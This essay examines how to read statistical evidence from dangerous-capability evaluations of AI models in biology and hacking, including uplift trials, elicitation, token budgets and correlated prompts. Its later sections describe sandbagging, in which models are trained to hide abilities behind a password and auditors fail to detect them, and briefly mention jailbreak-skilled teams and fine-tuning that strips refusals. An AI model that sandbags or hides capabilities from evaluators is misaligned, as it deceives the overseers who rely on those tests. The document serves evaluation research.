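Suppose 50 people attempt a task with an AI model and 50 attempt it without one, and the model doubles the true success rate from 10% to 20%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant only if the observed gap is at least about 14 percentage points. The true gap is 10 points, so this happens in only about 29% of such trials. In the other 71%, the evaluator would report "no significant uplift" even though the model doubled the success rate. If the groups had exactly the expected 5 and 10 successes, the p-value would be 0.16. The evaluator would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

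Under the law of likelihood, the non-significant result is only weak evidence that the model gives no uplift. The result has a 95% probability if the model gives no uplift and 71% if the model doubles the success rate, so it favours no uplift by only 1.3 to 1. The medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland complained in 1995 that doctors called trials with non-significant results "negative", which wrongly implied that they had shown no difference.

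#### Two studies from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants answered five written questions about stages in making a biological weapon, and graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Average accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was significant.

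One reason was the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests to make chance findings less likely when a researcher runs many. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, each test needed a p-value below 0.1%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting some real effect at the 5% level would have only a 27% chance at the 0.1% level. In a footnote, OpenAI reports that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

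The correction reduces false alarms but increases false passes. OpenAI acknowledged that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when assessing a model's risk, and it interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. But it also described the uplift as "at most" mild. That is harder to defend, because OpenAI said the study could detect only very large effects, and a non-significant result does not provide the upper limit on uplift that "at most" requires.

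*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND Corporation study. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and spent up to seven weeks writing a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Experts scored each plan's viability from 1 to 9. The plans averaged 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it (p = 0.64 for the difference). Mouton, Lucas and Guest concluded that planning a biological attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of the models.

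The comparison between teams is not enough to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI, calculated from the published scores, runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. This is evidence against a large average gain but is compatible with a modest one. The scores themselves support the conclusion better, because no plan, with or without AI, reached the range that the experts called satisfactory.

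Differences between teams also made the comparison noisy. Three extra teams took part. Two had little experience of biology or AI and, despite having AI models, produced the worst and third-worst plans of all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, produced the best plan, though Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers. They also wrote that future studies should be more sensitive. The headline of a post on the forum LessWrong, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (large language models), conveyed little of this caution.

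#### The 2026 laboratory trial

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a researcher's reflections on the trial described here, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial, which had 153 novices, was designed to test whether models with such scores also give practical help in a laboratory.

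Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance and randomly assigned participants to the internet group or the AI group. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their assignment. They then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, with harmless materials and no instruction in laboratory methods. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

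The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. The planned test was one-sided at the 5% level, and the planners wanted 90% power. They calculated that 75 people per group would be enough, but they had expected far more people to succeed:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates assumed in the plan | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
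| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The one-sided p-value was 0.759, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues then recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

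Other results suggest a modest benefit. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant among all participants. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of AI users completed the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The tasks other than the introductory one had 22 steps in total, and for 21 of these steps, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the step. In a Bayesian analysis of these steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

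These secondary results deserve less weight than the main one, because Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tasks they compared, and people who attended regularly may differ between the groups in ways that randomisation no longer balances. Still, "no significant difference in completing the core tasks" describes the trial better than the headline of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports both the lack of significance and the positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

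### Testing whether an uplift is small enough

Drug regulators faced the same problem when they had to decide whether a generic drug was equivalent to the original. Under an earlier rule, they accepted equivalence if a study showed no significant difference and had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20%. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration compared this rule with a better one. Under the old rule, a very precise study could fail to show equivalence because it detected a difference too small to matter to any patient.

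In Schuirmann's alternative, the researcher first sets a margin, Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. She then runs two one-sided tests. In one, the null hypothesis is that the new drug's effect is lower than the original's by Δ or more, and in the other, that it is higher by Δ or more. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she may conclude that the drugs are equivalent within the margin. She rejects both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

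Doctors often care about only one direction. In a non-inferiority trial, the researcher tries to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by Δ or more, and it doesn't matter if it is better. An AI evaluator also needs only one of the two tests, because a model that makes novices worse at a dangerous task is not a threat. Her null hypothesis is that the model raises the success rate by Δ or more, so danger is the null hypothesis, as it is at the gate. The model passes if

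upper 95% confidence bound for (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) < Δ.

In the laboratory trial, the observed difference was −1.4 percentage points. Hong and colleagues give a two-sided 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9 points, and the same method gives a one-sided upper bound of 5.4 points. If the plan had set a margin of 10 points, the result would have passed, and with a margin of 5 points it would have failed. The smaller the margin, the more people the trial needs. If the true success rate is 6.6% in both groups, these numbers give an 80% chance of a pass:

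| Margin | People needed per group | Would the 2026 result have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 76 | Yes |
| 5 points | about 300 | No |
| 2 points | about 1,900 | No |

The trial was therefore about the right size for a 10-point margin, but under that margin a model would be acceptable even if it raised novices' success rate from 6.6% to just under 16.6%. A two-point margin would be much more protective, but it would require nearly 4,000 people to spend eight weeks each in a laboratory. An evaluator who cannot run a trial that large can still report the bound from a smaller one and state which uplifts it failed to rule out.

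She must also decide whether to state the margin as a difference or a ratio. The interval for the ratio of success rates reached 2.62, so a doubling remained possible, even though the bound on the difference was 5.4 points and doubling the internet group's observed 6.6% would add 6.6. This is because the internet group's true success rate is also uncertain. If it were 3%, a doubling would add only three points. A ratio is better for estimating how much the model multiplies the number of capable attackers, and a difference for estimating how many it would add in a group of known size.

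A trial can need a margin, the largest difference the researchers are prepared to ignore, even when its overall result is clear. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, which rules out a small overall effect. But on one test of long virology answers, people scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, and the paper calls these scores "statistically similar". To show that they were similar, the researchers would have had to state a margin.

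### 95% confidence read as a 95% probability of safety

If a model never succeeds in 300 trials, we can have 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%. It is a mistake to read this as a 95% chance that the model is safe, because the share of passing models that are dangerous depends on which models are tested.

Suppose an evaluator tests a thousand models, of which 500 have a success rate of exactly 1%, which makes them dangerous, and 500 have a rate of 0.5%, which makes them safe. Each dangerous model has a 4.9% chance of passing and each safe one has a 22% chance, so about 25 dangerous models and 111 safe ones will pass. Of these 136 models, 18% are dangerous, yet the evaluator has the same "95% confidence" in each of them. If all thousand models had a rate of 1%, about 49 would pass, and all of those would be dangerous.

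People still mistake the confidence level for a probability, partly because the two are nearly equal under a uniform prior. Anyone who does this has in effect adopted that prior, usually without noticing.

### A p-value reported as an error rate

Hubbard and Bayarri think the most serious result of the textbook merger is that people confuse p-values with error rates. Researchers set a test's error rate, α, before they collect the data, and it is the same for every result, whereas a p-value depends on the data and, if the null hypothesis is true, varies from one repetition of the study to the next. In Gigerenzer's example, a researcher who sets α at 10% has the same error rate whether the p-value is 0.06 or 0.001.

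If a gate allows no successes, the p-value of a passing result equals the gate's error rate. The two differ in the 473-trial plan, which allows one success and passes a model with a 1% success rate 4.98% of the time. If a model has no successes under this plan, the p-value is 0.86%, and a developer might mistakenly announce that its procedure passes a dangerous model less than 1% of the time. The developer can report the 0.86% as a measure of how strongly this result counts against a 1% success rate, but the gate's error rate is still 4.98%.

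People also misread a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the finding is false. Suppose the earlier trial, with 50 people per group, were run on 1,000 models that give no uplift and 1,000 that double the success rate from 10% to 20%. About 10 of the trials without uplift and 31 of those with it would produce a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, so roughly a quarter of the findings with such a p-value would be false alarms. Hubbard and Bayarri say this misreading exaggerates the evidence against null hypotheses, and they blame that exaggeration for the many "significant" effects that later proved negligible.

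### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, a careful researcher may ask whether the study was large enough. Some answer by calculating the power the study would have had if the true effect were equal to the observed one. In *The Abuse of Power* (2001), the statisticians John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value, because each determines the other. For a two-sided test at the 5% level based on the normal distribution, the relationship is:

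| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.64 | 8% |

A non-significant result from such a test therefore always has an observed power below about 50%, however large the study. Observed power is also higher when the p-value is lower, which is when the data fit the null hypothesis worse, so people are mistaken when they treat a non-significant result with high observed power as good evidence of no effect.

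The calculation gives an absurd answer when the model fails every trial. The observed success rate is then zero, and a model whose true rate was zero would never succeed. The observed power to detect the capability is therefore zero, whether the evaluator ran three trials or 3,000.

Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake. They took the internet group's success rate from the data but chose the odds ratios of 2 and 3 themselves, so their power figures of 36% and 73% show how likely the trial was to detect effects large enough to matter. Even power of this kind is mainly useful for planning, and once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative. Judging by the variation in its published scores, the RAND study had only about an even chance of detecting a one-point gain in viability. Yet the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.8 points, so its results do count against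 a one-point gain.

### A threshold or null hypothesis changed after the result

Suppose a developer has promised to treat any model with a success rate of 1% or more as dangerous. It runs 300 trials and sees one success. The 95% upper bound is 1.57%, so the model fails. Someone at the company then argues that 1% was too cautious and that 2% would be more realistic. The bound is below 2%, so the model passes.

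Each calculation is correct by itself, but the 5% error rate no longer describes what the developer does. A developer willing to move the threshold to 2% has a rule that allows one success. If it would go as far as 3%, the rule allows three. It could also keep the threshold at 1% but switch the null hypothesis to "the model is safe". The model would then fail only if the test rejects safety at the 5% level, which would take seven successes.

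| Rule for 300 trials | Successes allowed | Chance of a pass at a 1% rate | Chance of a pass at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is the null hypothesis, threshold 1% | 0 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| The same, threshold 2% | 1 | 20% | 1.7% |
| The same, threshold 3% | 3 | 65% | 15% |
| Safety is the null hypothesis, threshold 1% | 6 | 97% | 61% |

Switching the null hypothesis does more harm than tripling the threshold, and it is easier to overlook because the developer can still say that it tested the model against a 1% threshold at the 5% level. A developer can abuse the margin in an uplift trial in the same way. If it saw the bound of 5.4 points in the laboratory trial and then declared a 10-point margin, it would be choosing a test it had already passed.

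Some changes of plan are harmless. Hong and colleagues lowered the yield required in one task to a fifth of the original figure after the trial had ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the original yield. They also replaced the planned test for the main outcome with one better suited to small numbers of successes. They made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour a particular result. In its 2024 study, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, and also published the results for other cut-offs. These showed that using 7 instead of 8 made little difference.

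### When combining methods is legitimate

Hubbard and Bayarri believe that mixing the schools has made statistical tests "all but meaningless" among applied researchers, although they also suggest a way to reconcile p-values with error rates. Mayo is more willing to combine methods. In *Gigerenzer at the PSA* (2016), she replies to Gigerenzer that there should be a way to recognise the "distinct questions and roles" of different methods. She objects to the common view that Neyman and Pearson's tests suit only industrial quality control and permit no inference. On that view, researchers confuse two theories when they use an error rate to interpret a result. Mayo thinks they are using the test properly.

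Royall's distinction between evidence, belief and action also supports combining the methods. An evaluator can fix the error rate of her gate before testing, report the likelihood ratio of the result, and let readers multiply it by their own prior odds. She makes a mistake if she treats one of these numbers as if it were another, or waits for the result and then reports whichever number looks best.

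The laboratory trial shows why readers also need to know which data went into each number. The main test gave no sign that AI helped people complete the core tasks, since four people completed them with AI and five without it. Yet the Bayesian model put the probability that AI did help at 77.8%, with an estimated success ratio of 1.32 and a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Most of this gap comes from the data each analysis used, rather than from a disagreement between statistical schools. A Bayesian analysis of only the core-task completions, with a uniform prior for each group's rate, would put the probability that AI helped at a little over one in three. The published figure is higher because the model also used results from the separate tasks, and the AI group did better on most of those.

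## When the test could not have found the capability

The calculations so far assume that a dangerous model succeeds at its true rate in every trial, so it can pass only by luck. But it may also pass because the evaluator used weak prompts or chose the wrong tasks, or because the model was sandbagging. More trials reduce sampling error, the error from seeing a limited number of attempts, but they don't fix these other problems.

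### A cap on the evidence

Let *s* be the probability that a dangerous model comes out clean however many trials the evaluator runs, because her test is blind to its capability. With probability 1 − *s* the test works, and the model comes out clean only by luck, with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The total probability of a clean result from a dangerous model is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model without the capability always comes out clean, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

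1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/*s*, but never exceeds it.

Suppose *s* is 20% in the running example. A dangerous model then has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.049 = 23.9% chance of a clean result, and the likelihood ratio falls from 20.4 to 4.2. For an evaluator who starts with an even prior, the probability of danger after the trials is 19% instead of 4.7%. Extra trials help very little:

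| Clean trials | Likelihood ratio if *s* = 0 | Likelihood ratio if *s* = 20% | Probability of danger if *s* = 0 | Probability of danger if *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 27% | 33% |
| 300 | 20.4 | 4.2 | 4.7% | 19% |
| 600 | 416 | 4.95 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 5.0 | 0.004% | 17% |

An evidentialist can therefore reach Royall's benchmark of 8 for fairly strong evidence only if *s* is below 12.5%, and his benchmark of 32 only if *s* is below about 3%.

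For the error-control school, the gate's stated rate of false passes is wrong. If the test cannot find the capability in one dangerous model in five, the gate passes 24% of models at the threshold instead of 4.9%, and more trials cannot bring this below 20%. The severity of the claim that the model is below the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.76. A strict tester who wants a guarantee for every dangerous model would put the severity at zero, because a model whose capability the test cannot find is certain to pass.

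For a Bayesian, the posterior odds of danger can't fall below *s* times the prior odds. If the model is dangerous, the probability that the test could not have found the capability rises from 20% before the trials to 84% after 300 clean ones. Better elicitation or better tasks would then be a better use of money than more trials. Cutting *s* from 20% to 5% raises the likelihood ratio after 300 trials to 10.4, which no number of extra trials could do with *s* at 20%.

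A value of 20% can come from several smaller risks. If weak elicitation and badly chosen tasks each have a 10% chance of hiding the capability, sandbagging has a 2% chance, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one hides it is 20.6%. In practice, a flaw may lower the success rate without reducing it to zero. If poor prompts cut a dangerous model's rate from 1% to 0.1%, the model has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 300 trials. More trials would eventually expose the capability, but the evaluator would need about ten times as many as at the 1% rate.

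### Under-elicitation

Elicitation can greatly change a model's measured success rate, as results from cybersecurity show. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its attempts. It exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that GPT-4o's published success rate on a set of hacking exercises was at most 40%, and that a later team reached 92% after five weeks of work.

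The computing budget matters too. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process in an attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, they measured the average gain over a typical published budget:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
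|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Part of the gain came from letting models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. Whether the higher figure is fair depends on whether the threat being tested for would provide similar feedback. Someone trying to break into a computer quickly finds out whether an attack has worked, whereas someone growing a virus may not.

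The other two benchmarks covered hacking. On a set of 71 exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, an evaluator could have run the attack a thousand times and seen only failures.

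A token limit can also make a failure ambiguous. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit in about 81% of the tasks it failed on a public hacking benchmark. Some of these tasks may have been beyond the model, but the results don't show which. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A developer that keeps the same token limit may therefore miss more of the capability of each new generation.

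Fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) can reveal abilities that prompts do not. OpenAI used it to test gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing, and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary version had scored zero only because it refused to answer, and the retrained version scored above human experts.

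After the same training, the model was still well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training data targeted that skill. Taking a majority vote among many answers did not help on the biology tests where Wallace and colleagues tried it. A poor score after this much effort to raise it is better evidence of inability than a poor score from a model that refuses to answer.

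### Tasks that miss the route to harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can test directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Failing a substitute counts strongly against the capability only if the real task requires the skill that the substitute tests. A model might do badly on obscure written questions and still guide a novice through the few steps that matter.

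Wallace and colleagues made this kind of argument about simulated networks, in which a model has to explore a system and chain several attacks together. They thought poor performance there was a strong sign that a model lacked skills needed for real attacks, though good performance would not prove it highly dangerous. The argument is weaker if attackers have a route to harm that needs none of those skills. If a dangerous model's ability is equally likely to lie in any of five routes and the evaluation covers four, the untested route alone makes *s* 20%.

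Kaur states the general problem using two distributions of requests, one in the test and one after release. Suppose a model succeeds only on a type of request that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of the model's misuse. Its success rate can be near zero in the test and near 100% after release, so a clean test result sets no limit on the rate after release unless the evaluator can link the two rates.

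Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users to see how far apart such distributions might be. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because most of those users were not attempting anything harmful. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and would rather see someone build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

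### Related trials counted as independent

Like repeated attempts at the same task, prompts written from the same template add less information than independent trials. Evaluators often write a few templates and produce many versions of each. The usual correction is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, as the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters, which here are templates. The effective number of trials is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

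Suppose the 300 prompts are ten versions each of 30 templates, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves 158 effective trials. A model with a 1% success rate would have a 20% chance of 158 clean trials. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. That gives a 12% chance of a clean result, compared with 4.9% for independent trials. With stronger correlation, the evidence nearly disappears:

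| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Chance of a clean result at a 1% rate (beta-binomial) | Likelihood ratio for *p* = 0 over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 4.9% | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 12% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 33 | 68% | 1.5 |

Correlations as high as 0.9 do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.896, so the design effect was about 40 and the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Repeated scores from the same AI model can also be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.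 An AI grader that misses a dangerous answer once will probably miss it again.

The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, and the cluster-adjusted standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for ordinary benchmarks would be zero. As with differences between tasks, the evaluator has to estimate ρ from easier versions of the tasks or from other models' results. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's exact tests assume independent trials, so they need the same check.

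Developers' reports may omit information that readers need. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had produced such a response, so a reader can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

### Sandbagging

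If a model recognises an evaluation and holds back, that one choice can determine the outcome of all 300 trials. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected. A model might also sandbag without choosing to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability by training may only hide it, and that a dishonest developer could hide it on purpose.

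Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove that the ability was still there. A second team, which did not know the password, spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging.

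The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, which made the sandbagging ones harder to identify. That difficulty matters less in a deployment decision, because the evaluator wants to know how well the model can perform, regardless of why it underperformed before.

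However, a correct demonstration of a dangerous task may be hazardous to produce, or may not exist. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that demonstrations from a restricted set of topics were often enough to recover a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues, however, found that training on tasks where their models were not sandbagging did not recover the hidden abilities. A model that hides only one ability can learn from demonstrations of other tasks without revealing the hidden one.

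Training can also teach a model a worse method than its own. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. If its trainers demonstrate only exact mathematical solutions, it may stop using simulations and score below its real ability.

### Estimating how often a test misses

The most direct way to estimate *s* is with positive controls. The evaluator runs the full procedure on models known to have the capability, with enough trials that chance has little effect, and counts how many get a clean result. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Kaur says nobody can weigh a clean result at all without that figure.

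The evaluator faces the same statistical problem here as with the model under test. If she catches every one of a number of capable models, she can put an upper confidence bound on *s* with the formula used earlier for the success rate, but each model now counts as one trial:

| Capable models tested, all caught | 95% upper bound on *s* | Cap on the likelihood ratio at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1.3 |
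| 10 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 20 |
| 299 | 0.997% | 100 |

Few evaluators could find 59 distinct models with a dangerous capability. These bounds also assume that the controls resemble a random sample of the dangerous models the gate might be used on. Controls that cooperate with the test provide no evidence about whether it would detect the capability in a model that sandbags. A subtle capability may also be harder to detect than an obvious one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats a test's sensitivity as a function of the level of danger instead of a single number.

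Models trained to hide a known ability are positive controls for sandbagging. In their main game, Taylor and colleagues restored the abilities of two out of two such models (the first row of the table), but they say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. Both models came from the same base model, and they suspect that models with a password may be easier to elicit than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier work. If simple prompts can recover the hidden ability, success may show only that the ability was badly hidden.

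Another check is to have a separate team repeat the elicitation. Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, entered AI agents in a large hacking competition alongside one from an outside team. The outside team's agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while Palisade's three solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. For an earlier contest, Palisade had tried to choose challenges so that AI could solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20.

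If two teams each had a 20% chance of missing a capability, and their misses were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. The cap on the likelihood ratio would rise from 5 to 25. But teams often read the same papers and use the same tools. If half of each team's 20% came from a shared cause, such as a technique nobody had yet invented, both would still miss the capability 11% of the time, and adding more teams could not bring this below 10%.

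Plotting score against computing budget can show whether a test may have missed a capability because the budget was too small. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability. A curve that levels off is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or poor tools may have caused it to level off. For a clean result, the curve is flat at zero, but a curve of completed attacks for the 20-hour network attack would also have been flat at zero below 30 million tokens. Evaluators can learn more by scoring partial progress. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps, so evaluators can see a model reach more of them with each larger budget and treat that as a warning before it completes the attack.

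### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or training, and they see no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. They add that a model might learn a missing skill from information it receives during use, so failing every component of a task in testing may not show that it can't do the whole task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise states that tests at the time were generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

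They make an exception, in principle, for misuse by people. The evaluator then needs to find only what an attacker could find, and she may have advantages such as a version of the model that never refuses, or the ability to fine-tune it. They thought evaluations in 2024 fell short even of this standard, and point out that the evaluator loses her advantage if someone steals the model's weights. They make no such exception for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

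Balesni and colleagues agree that a failed test proves little by itself, but think it can support an upper bound as part of an inability argument. The developer argues that a model cannot cause some harm and states what must be true for the tests to show this. On their account:

- the developer has identified every capability that could lead to the harm;
- the tests cover all of those capabilities, or failure on the tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones;
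- the tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model would do in use;
- the elicitation brings out close to the model's best performance, and the model is not sandbagging.

These assumptions break *s* into parts that people can examine separately. Outside experts can look for missing threats, and another team can repeat the elicitation. To rule out sandbagging, Balesni and colleagues suggest arguing that the model is incapable of it, monitoring its reasoning for signs of it, or training it away. The first two approaches are harder to rely on with newer models. Balesni and colleagues accept that developers have not yet confidently met many of the assumptions, and they know of no agreed procedure for showing that a list of threats is complete.

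Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that the reply is strongest when a red team can stand in for the attackers the developer fears. If the team is at least as capable as those attackers and fails to elicit the capability, they should fail too. A hundred full-time specialists probably outmatch any likely group of lone terrorists, and the developer can repeat the test as methods improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once anyone can download it, the red team would have to match the future efforts of every researcher in the world.

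Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that a clean result sets no upper bound by itself, but a gate can be useful without certainty. If the threat is an amateur using a model on a company's servers, a skilled team with fine-tuning access could make *s* small enough for a clean result to be useful evidence. Nobody has shown how to make *s* that small when the threat is a foreign intelligence service or the model itself.

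A safety margin can cover some of what remains unknown. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging and to build margins into their risk limits. Suppose a developer thinks better elicitation could multiply a model's success rate by ten. If the danger threshold is 1%, the developer could test against 0.1% instead, which takes 2,995 clean trials. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers inability arguments conservative only when the margin is large, as it was for GPT-2, an early language model far too weak to cause a catastrophe. It predicts that these arguments will become harder to use as AI improves, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

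## How AI developers justify a finding that a threshold is not crossed

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The model comes in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair supports the conclusion with expert ratings, test scores and a list of the model's weaknesses. It gives no error rate, likelihood ratio or prior probability.

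Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic's negative finding is about CB-2.

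### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic ran two automated tests relevant to CB-2. It developed both with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics from unpublished data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In the first test, the model receives RNA sequences with a measurement for each, but isn't told what the measurement means. It must predict the measurement for other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. In the second test, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. This test has no human scores for comparison.

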